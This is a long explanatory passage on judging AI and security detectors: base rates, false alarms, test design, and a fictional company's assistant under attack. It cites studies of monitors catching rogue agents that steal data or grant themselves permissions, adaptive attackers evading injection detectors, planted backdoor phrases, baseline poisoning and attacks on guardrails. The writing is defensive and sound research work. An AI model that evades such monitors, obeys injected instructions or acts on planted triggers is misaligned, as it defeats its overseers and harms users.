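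He also compared published test results with his requirement of one false alarm in 100,000 events. Several detectors, including all those he classed as anomaly detectors, had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been correct. Three other detectors came close to the requirement, but he doubted that they would do as well on real networks.

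The same formula gives a very low chance of attack when there is no alarm, mostly because attacks are rare. At the fictional company, the chance that a window is under attack is only 1 in 8,640 before anyone looks at the alarm. If the alarm catches 90% of attacks, the chance falls to about 1 in 85,000 for a window without an alarm.

### The fictional company's attack alarm

The company's general stress alarm had a precision of 30%, helped by the fact that one window in 36 was stressed. An alarm for attacks alone has a harder task. With one attacked window in 8,640 and a detection rate of 90%, the formula gives:

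| False alarm rate per window | Average time between false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 hours | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 days | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 35 days | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 347 days | 91% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the company gets nearly three false alarms a day and slightly less than one correct alarm a month. Halving the false alarm rate would double precision, while catching every attack would raise it only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

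False alarm rates are easier to compare when they are given per day. The assistant handles 2.88 million requests a day, so 2.88 false alarms a day is one per million requests. That sounds far better than 1% of windows, although the engineer receives the same alarms.

An alarm with 1% precision is still informative, because an attack is about 89 times as likely after the alarm as before it. With the costs assumed earlier for a loss of 100 units, a 1% probability is just enough to justify logging full prompts and tool calls, but not enough to justify removing the email tool.

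Requiring two alarms to agree can greatly increase precision. If the second alarm also has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and the two are independent in both normal and attacked windows, both sound in 1 normal window in 10,000 and in 81% of attacks. Precision rises to 48%. But if one customer's strange documents often set off both alarms, so that the second sounds during 30% of the first's false alarms, precision is only 3%.

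### StepShield at different base rates

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that monitor AI agents as they write and run code. An agent counts as rogue if it departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by sending passwords to an outsider. The best detector uses the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step before the agent carries it out. It flagged 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of clean ones. The researchers calculated that 60% of its alarms would be right if 8.1% of runs were rogue.

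The 8.1% comes from a collection of 7,935 runs that the researchers assembled. If only one run in 1,000 were rogue, the same detector's precision would be about 1.7%:

$$\frac{0.001\times0.954}{0.001\times0.954+0.999\times0.056}\approx0.017$$

The 60% precision estimate is also uncertain. Felicia and colleagues measured both rates on a separate set of 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, so 5.6% means six false alarms. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 11.6%. That uncertainty alone puts precision between 42% and 77%, even at a base rate of 8.1%. The calculation also assumes that the detector would be wrong equally often on ordinary work, but each clean run had the same task as one of the rogue runs.

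Another model, o4-mini, caught fewer rogue runs (88%) but raised false alarms on only 0.9% of clean ones. The researchers preferred GPT-4.1-mini for its balance of detection and cost. But if one run in 1,000 were rogue, o4-mini's precision would be about 9%, roughly five times that of GPT-4.1-mini. This advantage may not be real, because 0.9% of the 108 clean runs is a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 5%.

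### Why anomaly detectors disappointed in practice

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had done so much better in other fields. They pointed to the consequences of errors, the difference between unusual and harmful activity, the variability of normal traffic and the difficulty of evaluating detectors soundly.

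Errors still do more harm in security than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack may be very expensive. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a survey in which just over half of respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly. At four hours each, the fictional company's three false alarms a day would keep more than one engineer busy full time, although many false alarms would take less time than a case that needs repairs.

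Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, ran the survey for its 2026 report on behavioural security. The company benefits when security teams think they need better baselines, and the article gives no sample size, so the percentages are rough evidence at best.

Sommer and Paxson's second reason was that a detector finds unusual activity, while an operator needs to know whether it is harmful. AI agents present the same problem. Help Net Security explains that a record may show that an agent opened a file, but a security team needs to know the agent's assignment to judge whether it had a reason to open it. Language models have probably reduced this problem, because they can read the assignment. In StepShield, a detector with 847 fixed text patterns raised false alarms on 77.8% of clean runs, compared with 5.6% for the language model.

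Normal traffic also varies widely, and agents may have made this worse. Nearly half of the survey's respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. One software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. An agent created for a single job may be gone before it has a history to compare its behaviour with, and a change of model can make an existing baseline useless.

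About 72% of the survey's respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people, even though 76% had baselines for people's sign-ins and only about half had them for AI agents. Some respondents may have been judging how predictable a scheduled backup is, which is weak evidence about an agent that chooses its own steps.

Detectors are hard to test because organisations rarely release records of real attacks. Felicia and colleagues had seen agents misbehave in real use but couldn't publish the proprietary logs. Instead, they had GPT-4o and Claude 3 write test runs from 127 incident patterns, and they acknowledge that these runs look cleaner than real logs. The runs are labelled in much more detail than older tests, but the detector's false alarm rate on agents in use at a company is still unknown.

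### Tests that flatter a detector

Wu and Keogh, in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress* (2021), examined popular collections of test data for signals measured over time. They found that one line of code could solve many of the test problems, such as by flagging any reading above a fixed value. A complicated detector that succeeds on such data may be no better than a simple limit. Some labels were wrong, which penalises a detector for finding a real anomaly that the labeller missed. Some collections had far too many anomalies. In others, the anomalies were mostly near the end of the recording, so a detector could score well by flagging late readings.

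The way a test counts successes can be just as misleading. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags one reading during an anomaly gets credit for detecting every reading in it. Kim, Choi and colleagues showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) that even a detector that assigns random scores can look excellent under this rule.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that attacks last an hour, that a monitor takes a reading every 30 seconds, and that 5% of all readings fall within an attack. A program that flags 2% of readings at random detects 2% of the attacked readings with a precision of 5%. Each attack has 120 readings, so the chance that the program flags at least one is

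$$1-0.98^{120}\approx 0.91$$

With point adjustment, the random program has a detection rate of 91% and a precision of 71%, and it scores higher the longer the attacks last.

Counting whole events can be reasonable, because one timely alarm may be enough to stop an attack. But the test should count false alarms in comparable units and compare the detector with a random one that has the same alarm rate. It should also check when each alarm came, because an alarm at the end of an hour-long attack may be too late, and one before the attack began was false when it sounded.

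Felicia and colleagues recorded the step at which each rogue run went wrong, so they could check the timing of the alarms. The detector with fixed patterns flagged 86% of rogue runs, but more than three quarters of those alarms came while the agent was still behaving properly. Only 23% came within three steps of the violation, about the same as for alarms placed at random (24%). The detector caught about 20% of all rogue runs in time, compared with 85% for the language model.

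The language model's timing was worse for some kinds of harm. Of the runs it detected, it flagged every supply-chain attack within three steps of the violation, but only 78% of data thefts and 72% of cases in which the agent gave itself extra permissions. Each category had only about 18 rogue runs, so the ranking is uncertain. The fictional company worries most about a leaked customer file, so the data theft figure matters more to it than the average.

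Test traffic can also be too similar to training traffic. In a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors hadn't seen, but false alarms didn't rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the attacks had changed between training and testing while the normal traffic had stayed much the same. He couldn't check because he couldn't get the data under US export restrictions.

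### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A test of an out-of-distribution detector usually measures how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. An operator may care more about whether the model's answer is wrong. Suppose the model answers 600 of 10,000 requests wrongly, and the detector flags the 100 most unusual requests. If 30 of those get wrong answers, flagged requests are about five times as likely as the rest to be answered wrongly. But the detector has caught only 30 of the 600 errors, and the other 70 flags are on correct answers.

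Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a monitor by the model errors it catches. They call inputs that the model gets wrong "out of model scope". In their experiments on popular datasets, very good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those results didn't identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data usually contains examples that the finished model gets wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept all of these examples.

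The same view appears in later papers on other systems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, calls out-of-distribution detection a rough proxy for errors at best. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting failures.

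*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) describes one way a large error can escape detection. A robot's model predicts what will happen after each control command, and a detector checks whether the prediction looks familiar. Take a familiar command for which the model's error is ε₀, and change the command by an amount *d*. If the real outcome moves by at least *md* and the prediction moves by at most *Ld*, then

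$$\text{new error} \ge (m-L)\,d-\varepsilon_0$$

With *m* = 1, *L* = 0.1 and *d* = 2, the real outcome moves by at least 2 units, but the prediction moves by at most 0.2. The error is therefore at least 1.8 − ε₀, yet the prediction may still look familiar. So a model that responds too little to its inputs can make errors that its own detector misses.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that many popular detectors don't even test whether an input comes from a new distribution. These detectors reuse a classifier trained only on familiar categories, and check whether its internal features look unusual or its answer is uncertain. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat.

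Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on pictures of dogs. A standard detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. In larger experiments, keeping only the most relevant features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the new data, and features that helped with one new dataset could make detection worse on others. The researchers argue that larger models, groups of models and training on extra outliers don't solve the basic problem.

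Hodge and colleagues point out that safety guarantees can't be assumed to hold outside the conditions a system was designed for, so these detectors may be useful even when the answer is correct. This is a good reason for the fictional company to keep its anomaly detector, but the argument depends on the detector recognising new conditions, and Li and colleagues dispute that such detectors do. Another option is to keep the existing methods and test how well they detect errors, since many of them can be used to detect either errors or new conditions.

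*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that rejects a result if the model's internal representation lacks the features that the output normally depends on, even when the image looks valid and the output is confident. The paper calls such inputs out of model scope, although Guérin and colleagues use the term for wrong answers. A company would need access to the model's internals to use this method. The practical choice for the fictional company is to measure wrong answers with random hand checks and treat the anomaly rate as evidence about the traffic.

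### How people respond to false alarms

In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of the US retailer Target. A detection tool raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) use the case to show that detecting an attack doesn't help if people distrust the alarm.

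It is not well known how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on the question in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. By that standard, even one false alarm per 10,000 windows would be too many for the fictional company's attack alarm.

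Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks, and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent said that about 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200. The 99% in the paper's title comes from a single interviewee. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, so neither group is a random sample.

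They also found that analysts use "false positive" for two things. Sometimes the tool is wrong. More often, the researchers say, the tool has correctly found what it was looking for, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. They call this a benign trigger. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. Other alarms come from crude rules. One customer sold a drop table, a piece of furniture, and every sale set off an alarm for the database command with the same name.

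If the detector misreads its data, engineers need to fix it. If the trigger is benign, they can instead add information about the organisation or make an exception. Suppose 60 of the fictional company's 86 false alarms a month come from one customer's nightly upload of scanned contracts. Excluding that upload would raise precision from 1.0% to 3.3%, but an attacker who got into the customer's account could then hide instructions in the contracts without raising an alarm. A narrower exception would ignore only the unusual format and keep checking the text for injections.

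Analysts make mistakes too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases, they correctly judged whether an alarm pointed to a real security problem, but they rarely gave a correct justification.

At the fictional company, an engineer with 83% accuracy would mistake about 15 of the 86 monthly false alarms for attacks. The engineer would also dismiss 17% of the correct alarms, lowering the detection rate from 90% to 75%. After this check, the precision of the remaining alarms would still be only about 5%. The 83% is uncertain because it comes from just 12 participants, and accuracy may differ between real and false alarms, but a manual check clearly shouldn't be treated as perfect.

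Incentives can increase the number of alarms. Some analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on doubtful alarms to avoid blame or fines. Pressure to close cases quickly can have the opposite effect. If the fictional company rewards its engineers for the number of alarms they close, it should expect them to dismiss some real attacks.

### Testing the company's alarm

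The fictional company wants to show that its attack alarm has a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 and a detection rate above 90%. It could test the alarm as follows:

1. Write down what counts as an attack, when it begins and how soon an alarm must follow to be useful.
2. Fix the signals, baseline and threshold, using older data only. A change after the test has begun means starting again.
3. Run the alarm on live traffic without letting it trigger any response. Investigate each alarm, and record whether it was an attack, a benign trigger or a detector error. Check a random sample of quiet windows too.
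4. Stage attacks on a copy of the service, with fake customer files and an email tool that can't send anything outside the company.
5. Give the same data to a random alarm and to a simple limit on each signal. If they do nearly as well, the test was too easy or the detector isn't worth its cost.
6. Calculate precision for several plausible base rates, using the pessimistic ends of the measured ranges.

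The amount of data needed follows from a short calculation. If the true false alarm rate is *f*, the probability of no alarms in *n* independent normal windows is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *f*, the company needs enough windows to make this probability 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this is about 30,000 windows, or 104 days. The same reasoning gives the number of staged attacks, with missed attacks in place of false alarms:

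| Claim | Data needed with no errors | Data needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate below 1 in 100 | 299 windows (1 day) | 473 windows (under 2 days) |
| False alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 windows (10 days) | About 4,700 windows (16 days) |
| False alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 windows (104 days) | About 47,400 windows (165 days) |
| Detection rate above 90% | 29 attacks | 46 attacks |

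The company has to choose a column before it starts the test. If it planned for no errors and then extended the test after each failure, it would give a poor detector repeated chances to pass.

Even a good detector can fail the test. One with a true false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 30,000 windows. One that catches 95% of attacks has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. A failed test therefore means that the company hasn't shown the alarm to be good enough, though it may still be as good as claimed.

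The company's ten days of records are too few to establish how often the attack alarm is wrong. Even if the alarm had stayed silent in all 2,800 normal windows, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 900. With 90% of attacks detected, as few as 9% of its alarms could be correct.

The 104 days are also a minimum. Neighbouring windows aren't independent, so the company may need a much longer record. It could save time by replaying archived traffic, if the archive contains every signal the alarm uses. At the assumed base rate, 104 days of live traffic would contain three or four attacked windows. If the engineers don't recognise these windows as attacked, they will count any correct alarm as false and any missed attack as a normal window.

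The 29 staged attacks have to differ in the ways that real attacks do. Sending the same hidden instruction 29 times mostly tests whether the alarm recognises that instruction. The company should vary the wording, the type of document and the goal, and stage some attacks during busy hours, when its injection classifier may time out. To make a separate claim about each kind of attack, it needs the alarm to catch 29 attacks of that kind. Even then, the test covers only attacks the company thought of, and a real attacker can adapt after a failed attempt.

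Testers should also measure how long detection takes in each staged attack. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) evaluates monitors by how quickly they detect a change under a fixed limit on false alarms. Stricter limits usually mean longer delays, so detectors are comparable only at the same limit. The fictional company could allow an average of one false alarm every 35 days and choose the detector that responds fastest. If the loss from an attack builds up evenly over half an hour, a detector that takes 15 minutes can prevent at most half of it, even if it catches every attack.

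## When an attacker can influence the readings

The staged attacks in the company's test stay the same after the alarm detects them, but a real attacker can learn how the alarm works and adapt. Many of the readings also depend on what outsiders send. The stress estimate assumes that attacks look unusual, that the baseline is clean, that each alarm's stated cause is correct, and that the record is complete. Anyone who can send requests may be able to disguise an attack or set off an alarm on purpose. Contaminating the baseline takes patience or access to stored data, and deleting records usually requires a break-in.

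### Detection rates against an attacker who adapts

A detection rate is an average over the attacks in the test. Suppose the company's records contain ten equally common kinds of attack, and its alarm always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. The detection rate is 90%, and it stays there as long as attackers keep using the ten kinds equally often. An attacker who knows what the alarm misses will use only the tenth kind, and the detection rate will fall to zero even though the alarm hasn't changed.

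An attacker who doesn't know how the alarm works can learn by trial and error. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of escaping detection, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) that at least one of 20 attempts will escape. On the company's own service, those attempts would also set off about 18 alarms, which would give the engineers time to react. The engineers would get no warning if the attacker practised on another copy of the same classifier.

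*AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of the defence, those who know it exists, and those who know its exact rule. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they measure only how the defence performs against unaware attackers, and the paper does not claim that the defence is robust against attackers who know its rule. Operators should look for a similar statement of which attackers were tested alongside any published detection rate.

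Detectors of adversarial inputs have repeatedly failed tests against adaptive attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), such attackers bypassed every detector evaluated, even when detectors were combined. Detectors are still worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector that does 10% better on a fixed set of attacks is typically not measurably harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

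The company should therefore also calculate its risk with a detection rate of zero. If the injection classifier catches none of the 200 planted instructions, the expected loss on healthy servers rises from 20 units to 200. Protection then depends on the model's caution and on the check of the recipient's address, which doesn't rely on recognising the attacker's wording.

### Attacks in the baseline

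An anomaly detector learns to treat whatever its baseline contains as normal. An attacker can exploit a moving baseline by raising a signal slowly. Attack data can also enter a baseline by accident, for example when an engineer archives a period as normal because nobody noticed the attack in it.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the damage with recordings from a water-treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings, then trained them again after adding attack readings labelled as normal. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision *P* and detection rate *D* as 2*PD*/(*P* + *D*) and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

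| Detector | F1 with a clean baseline | F1 after adding 1% attack readings |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reconstructs sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local density of neighbours | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Angles between neighbours | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | At least 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours did badly, probably because a few attack readings mislabelled as normal are enough to give a later attack close neighbours. An isolation forest builds each tree from 256 readings, of which only two or three would be contaminated. The fictional company uses such a forest, but its stability is only limited reassurance, because the forest in this test missed 42% of the attack readings even with a clean baseline.

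The added readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, sometimes from adjacent moments, so the results may exaggerate how much such readings harm the detection of new attacks. The results may also understate the harm, because Ozbek and colleagues set every alarm threshold with clean, labelled data, which a company with a contaminated archive may not have.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) recommends cleaning the data before training, because large neural networks easily memorise the attacks in it. But cleaning requires a way to recognise the attacks, which is the original problem. Before approving a new fixed baseline, an engineer can run the old detector on the new data and investigate what it flags, though this will miss attacks that the old detector doesn't flag.

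### A model that improved while an attacker took control

An attacker who contaminates a model's training data can make its performance figures look better. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested models under changing data, scarce data, contamination and shortages of computing resources. Their contamination test used a classifier that predicted from the text whether posts in 11 Telegram channels about war would be widely forwarded.

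The simulated attacker put a rare phrase into some of the widely forwarded training posts, so the classifier learned to treat the phrase as a sign of popularity. The attacker could then add it to any post to change the prediction. These are the results without contamination and at its strongest:

| Measure | No contamination | Strongest contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's posts misread as popular | 28% | 88% |
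| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Coverage (target 0.90) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Change in how the model decides (limit 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The planted phrase made the contaminated task easier, so accuracy rose. An engineer who watched accuracy and coverage (how often the model's set of plausible answers includes the right one) would have concluded that the model was improving.

The last measure compares the weight that the model gives to each feature of the text, φ, with the weights in a trusted reference version, φ₀:

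$$S = 1-\cos(\varphi,\varphi_0)$$

*S* is zero if the model relies on the same features in the same proportions. It rose with the attacker's success (correlation 0.79), and half of the 20 features that gained the most weight belonged to the planted phrase.

However, *S* never reached the paper's own limit of 0.20 during the attacks, so an alarm set there would not have gone off. A limit of 0.15 would have caught the strongest attack, but *S* also rises without an attacker, and it reached 0.33 when the model had only 300 training posts. The strongest attack altered 80% of the widely forwarded training posts, so a simple list of newly common phrases would probably have exposed it too.

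Shakhovska and colleagues also prove that measures of a model's answers can't detect every such attack. Take a model that gives input *x* the score *s*(*x*), and a second model with the score

$$s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v(x)$$

where *v* is 1 if the planted phrase is present and 0 otherwise. If no test input contains the phrase, the two models give identical answers, and no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish them. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are in practice.

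Finding the difference requires looking inside the model or testing it with the phrase. In the study's experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack succeeded 99% of the time once a fifth of one class's training examples contained the trigger. An inspection of the model's internals missed the attack, using only clean inputs. If the fictional company rents its model and can't inspect the weights, it can only test with the phrase.

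### Resource shortage as a separate stress

The same study treats resource shortage as a separate stress. A model that judged sentiment from speech, sound and video had an error rate of 0.43 when sound and video had full bandwidth, and 0.51 when they had 15%. This is modest evidence, because the error rate was already high at full bandwidth and because a poor connection also changes the inputs, much as unfamiliar data would.

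A test of model compression gives better evidence. Shakhovska and colleagues removed the 70% of the text classifier's weights that were closest to zero, to imitate weaker hardware. This changed the model but not its inputs. *S* reached 0.26, above the limit, while coverage was 0.88, still just acceptable.

A shortage can also be part of an attack. *From Shield to Target* (2026) examines denial-of-service attacks on the guardrails that check what AI agents do. At the fictional company, documents go through unchecked when the injection classifier times out. Holding them until the classifier can check them would prevent this, but an attacker could then delay every customer's documents by overloading the classifier.

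### False alarms on purpose

Anyone can raise the company's count of failed requests by sending requests that are bound to fail. The count is then correct, but the rise isn't caused by a fault, as it usually would be. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) showed that such requests can mislead AI agents that manage computer systems. The requests put misleading text into the monitoring data, and agents that read it took actions that harmed those systems. The paper's defence, which sanitises text that comes from users, reliably blocked the attacks in the researchers' own experiments without affecting the agents' normal work.

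*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who falsely reports failures of a safe software library to make a coding agent recommend a malicious one. Its suggested checks include whether one customer accounts for most of the bad results and whether someone has changed the rule that defines success.

If a system applies restrictions automatically, attackers can also try to trigger them. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that use a safeguard's false positives to block legitimate users. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) lists two ways to defeat a detector: harmless prompts that look malicious and attacks that the detector misses.

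The fictional company loses 3 units for every half-hour that the email tool is removed. An attacker who keeps the readings high all day therefore causes a loss of 144 units without getting any instructions past the classifier. That is more than the 100 units the company expects to lose in an attack on overloaded servers. Requiring an engineer to restore the tool increases the loss at night, when one short burst of high readings could disable the tool for eight hours and lose the company 48 units.

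The break-even formula for restrictions assumed that the company's response doesn't affect how often suspicious readings occur. If attackers can provoke a response, the company has more reason to choose one that does little harm when the alarm is false. Asking users to confirm each email would cost 24 units over a whole day. The company could also restrict only the accounts and documents that produced the injection hits, or count at most two hits per account. With that limit, an attacker would need eight accounts to add the 16 extra hits of the bad window. The limit helps less against someone who controls hundreds of accounts.

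Removing the tool automatically makes more sense after a sign that is hard to fake, such as the assistant trying to email a forbidden address. An outsider would normally have to get an instruction past both the classifier and the model to produce that sign, and the restriction would then be justified.

False alarms can do lasting damage if an AI agent acts on them. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests how agents react when someone accuses them of mistakes they didn't make. In one scenario, the harmful outcome is that the agent deletes a valid reminder and publishes a false cancellation. An agent should therefore check the state of the system before undoing any work in response to an alarm.

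### Independent signals and decoys

An attacker finds it harder to falsify two sources consistently than one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes comparing measurements, logs and traces (records of a request's path through the system), and distrusting them if they differ by more than a limit set using clean data. The fictional company could compare the requests counted at the entrance to its network with those in the assistant's log. If the count at the entrance is 10,000 and the log contains 9,600, 400 requests are missing from the log.

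Agreement between sensors doesn't prove that their readings are right, since related sensors can be wrong together. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of gaining control of each of two sensors. The chance of controlling both is 1% if the two events are independent, but 10% if the same administrator password gives access to both.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* applies the same idea to injection detectors and recommends combining signals that work by different mechanisms. The failure of combined detectors in *The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't necessarily contradict this, because wording that fools one text classifier may well fool a similar one, while a check on where an instruction came from doesn't depend on its wording. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much harder an attack becomes.

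An attacker who recognises a decoy credential can avoid it or use it to trigger an alarm on purpose, although the alarm still shows that somebody has reached the place where the company hid the decoy. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out another risk. Logs contain text that the attacker chose, such as file names, and decoys attract more of it, so a language model that analyses the logs may read instructions from the attacker. The paper recommends separating what the hosting provider recorded from what the client supplied, and marking the client's text as data that the model must not obey.

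### Records that reveal gaps

In the threat model of *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an intruder who controls some of the machines can drop, delay, replay or invent readings, and may alter part of the older logs. Even an unaltered log can leave out evidence of an attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a user ran a delete command, but not that an attacker had manipulated the information that led an AI system to suggest it.

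One protection is to store a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping hashes and identifiers because storing the full content of long runs is expensive. He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, extend the idea to certify whether a log is complete:

1. The program that produces the records numbers them consecutively and groups them into batches.
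2. It adds the hash of the previous batch to each new one and signs the result with a secret key.
3. A collector checks the signature, the numbering and the link to the previous batch before it stores anything.
4. At intervals, the collector saves the latest number and hash in a separate place, so that nobody can cut off the end of the log unnoticed.

If *b*<sub>k</sub> is the content of batch *k* and *H* is the hash function, the fingerprints form a chain:

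$$h_k = H(h_{k-1},\, b_k)$$

Changing an old batch changes its fingerprint and breaks the link to the next one. When someone searches the log, a verifier reports it as complete only if the signatures are valid, the chain is unbroken, no number is missing, the record format is known, and the end matches the separate copy. If a complete log shows no errors for a given hour, the system recorded none then.

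He and Yu tested this with 60 queries about whether a healthy service had suffered faults during an incident in a neighbouring one. In all 60 cases, their prototype correctly certified that it hadn't. AI agents that used ordinary logs wrongly suspected the healthy service 26.7% of the time. In 30 further trials with artificial network losses, the verifier reported every log as incomplete, 28 times because of a gap and twice because the end was missing.

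Judging by these numbers alone, the error rate could be as high as about 5% for the control queries and 10% for the gaps. But the verifier follows fixed rules, so its reliability depends more on whether its conditions hold than on the number of trials. The guarantee doesn't cover a compromised program that produces the records, a dishonest collector, a stolen key, or events the system wasn't set up to record. An intruder who controls the assistant's server could sign a correctly numbered series of false records.

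Recent records are also vulnerable until the collector saves its next separate copy. In He and Yu's cost calculation, the collector saves one every 1,024 records, which is about 31 seconds of the fictional company's traffic at one record per request.

Numbering reveals a gap only when a later batch arrives, so the company also needs a deadline for each report. A missing report is only weak evidence of an attack, and an attacker could silence the injection classifier to provoke a restriction. The company could respond by paging an engineer and asking users to confirm emails until the reports resume. An intruder who keeps sending normal-looking reports would avoid this warning, so at least one count should come from a machine that the assistant's servers can't control.
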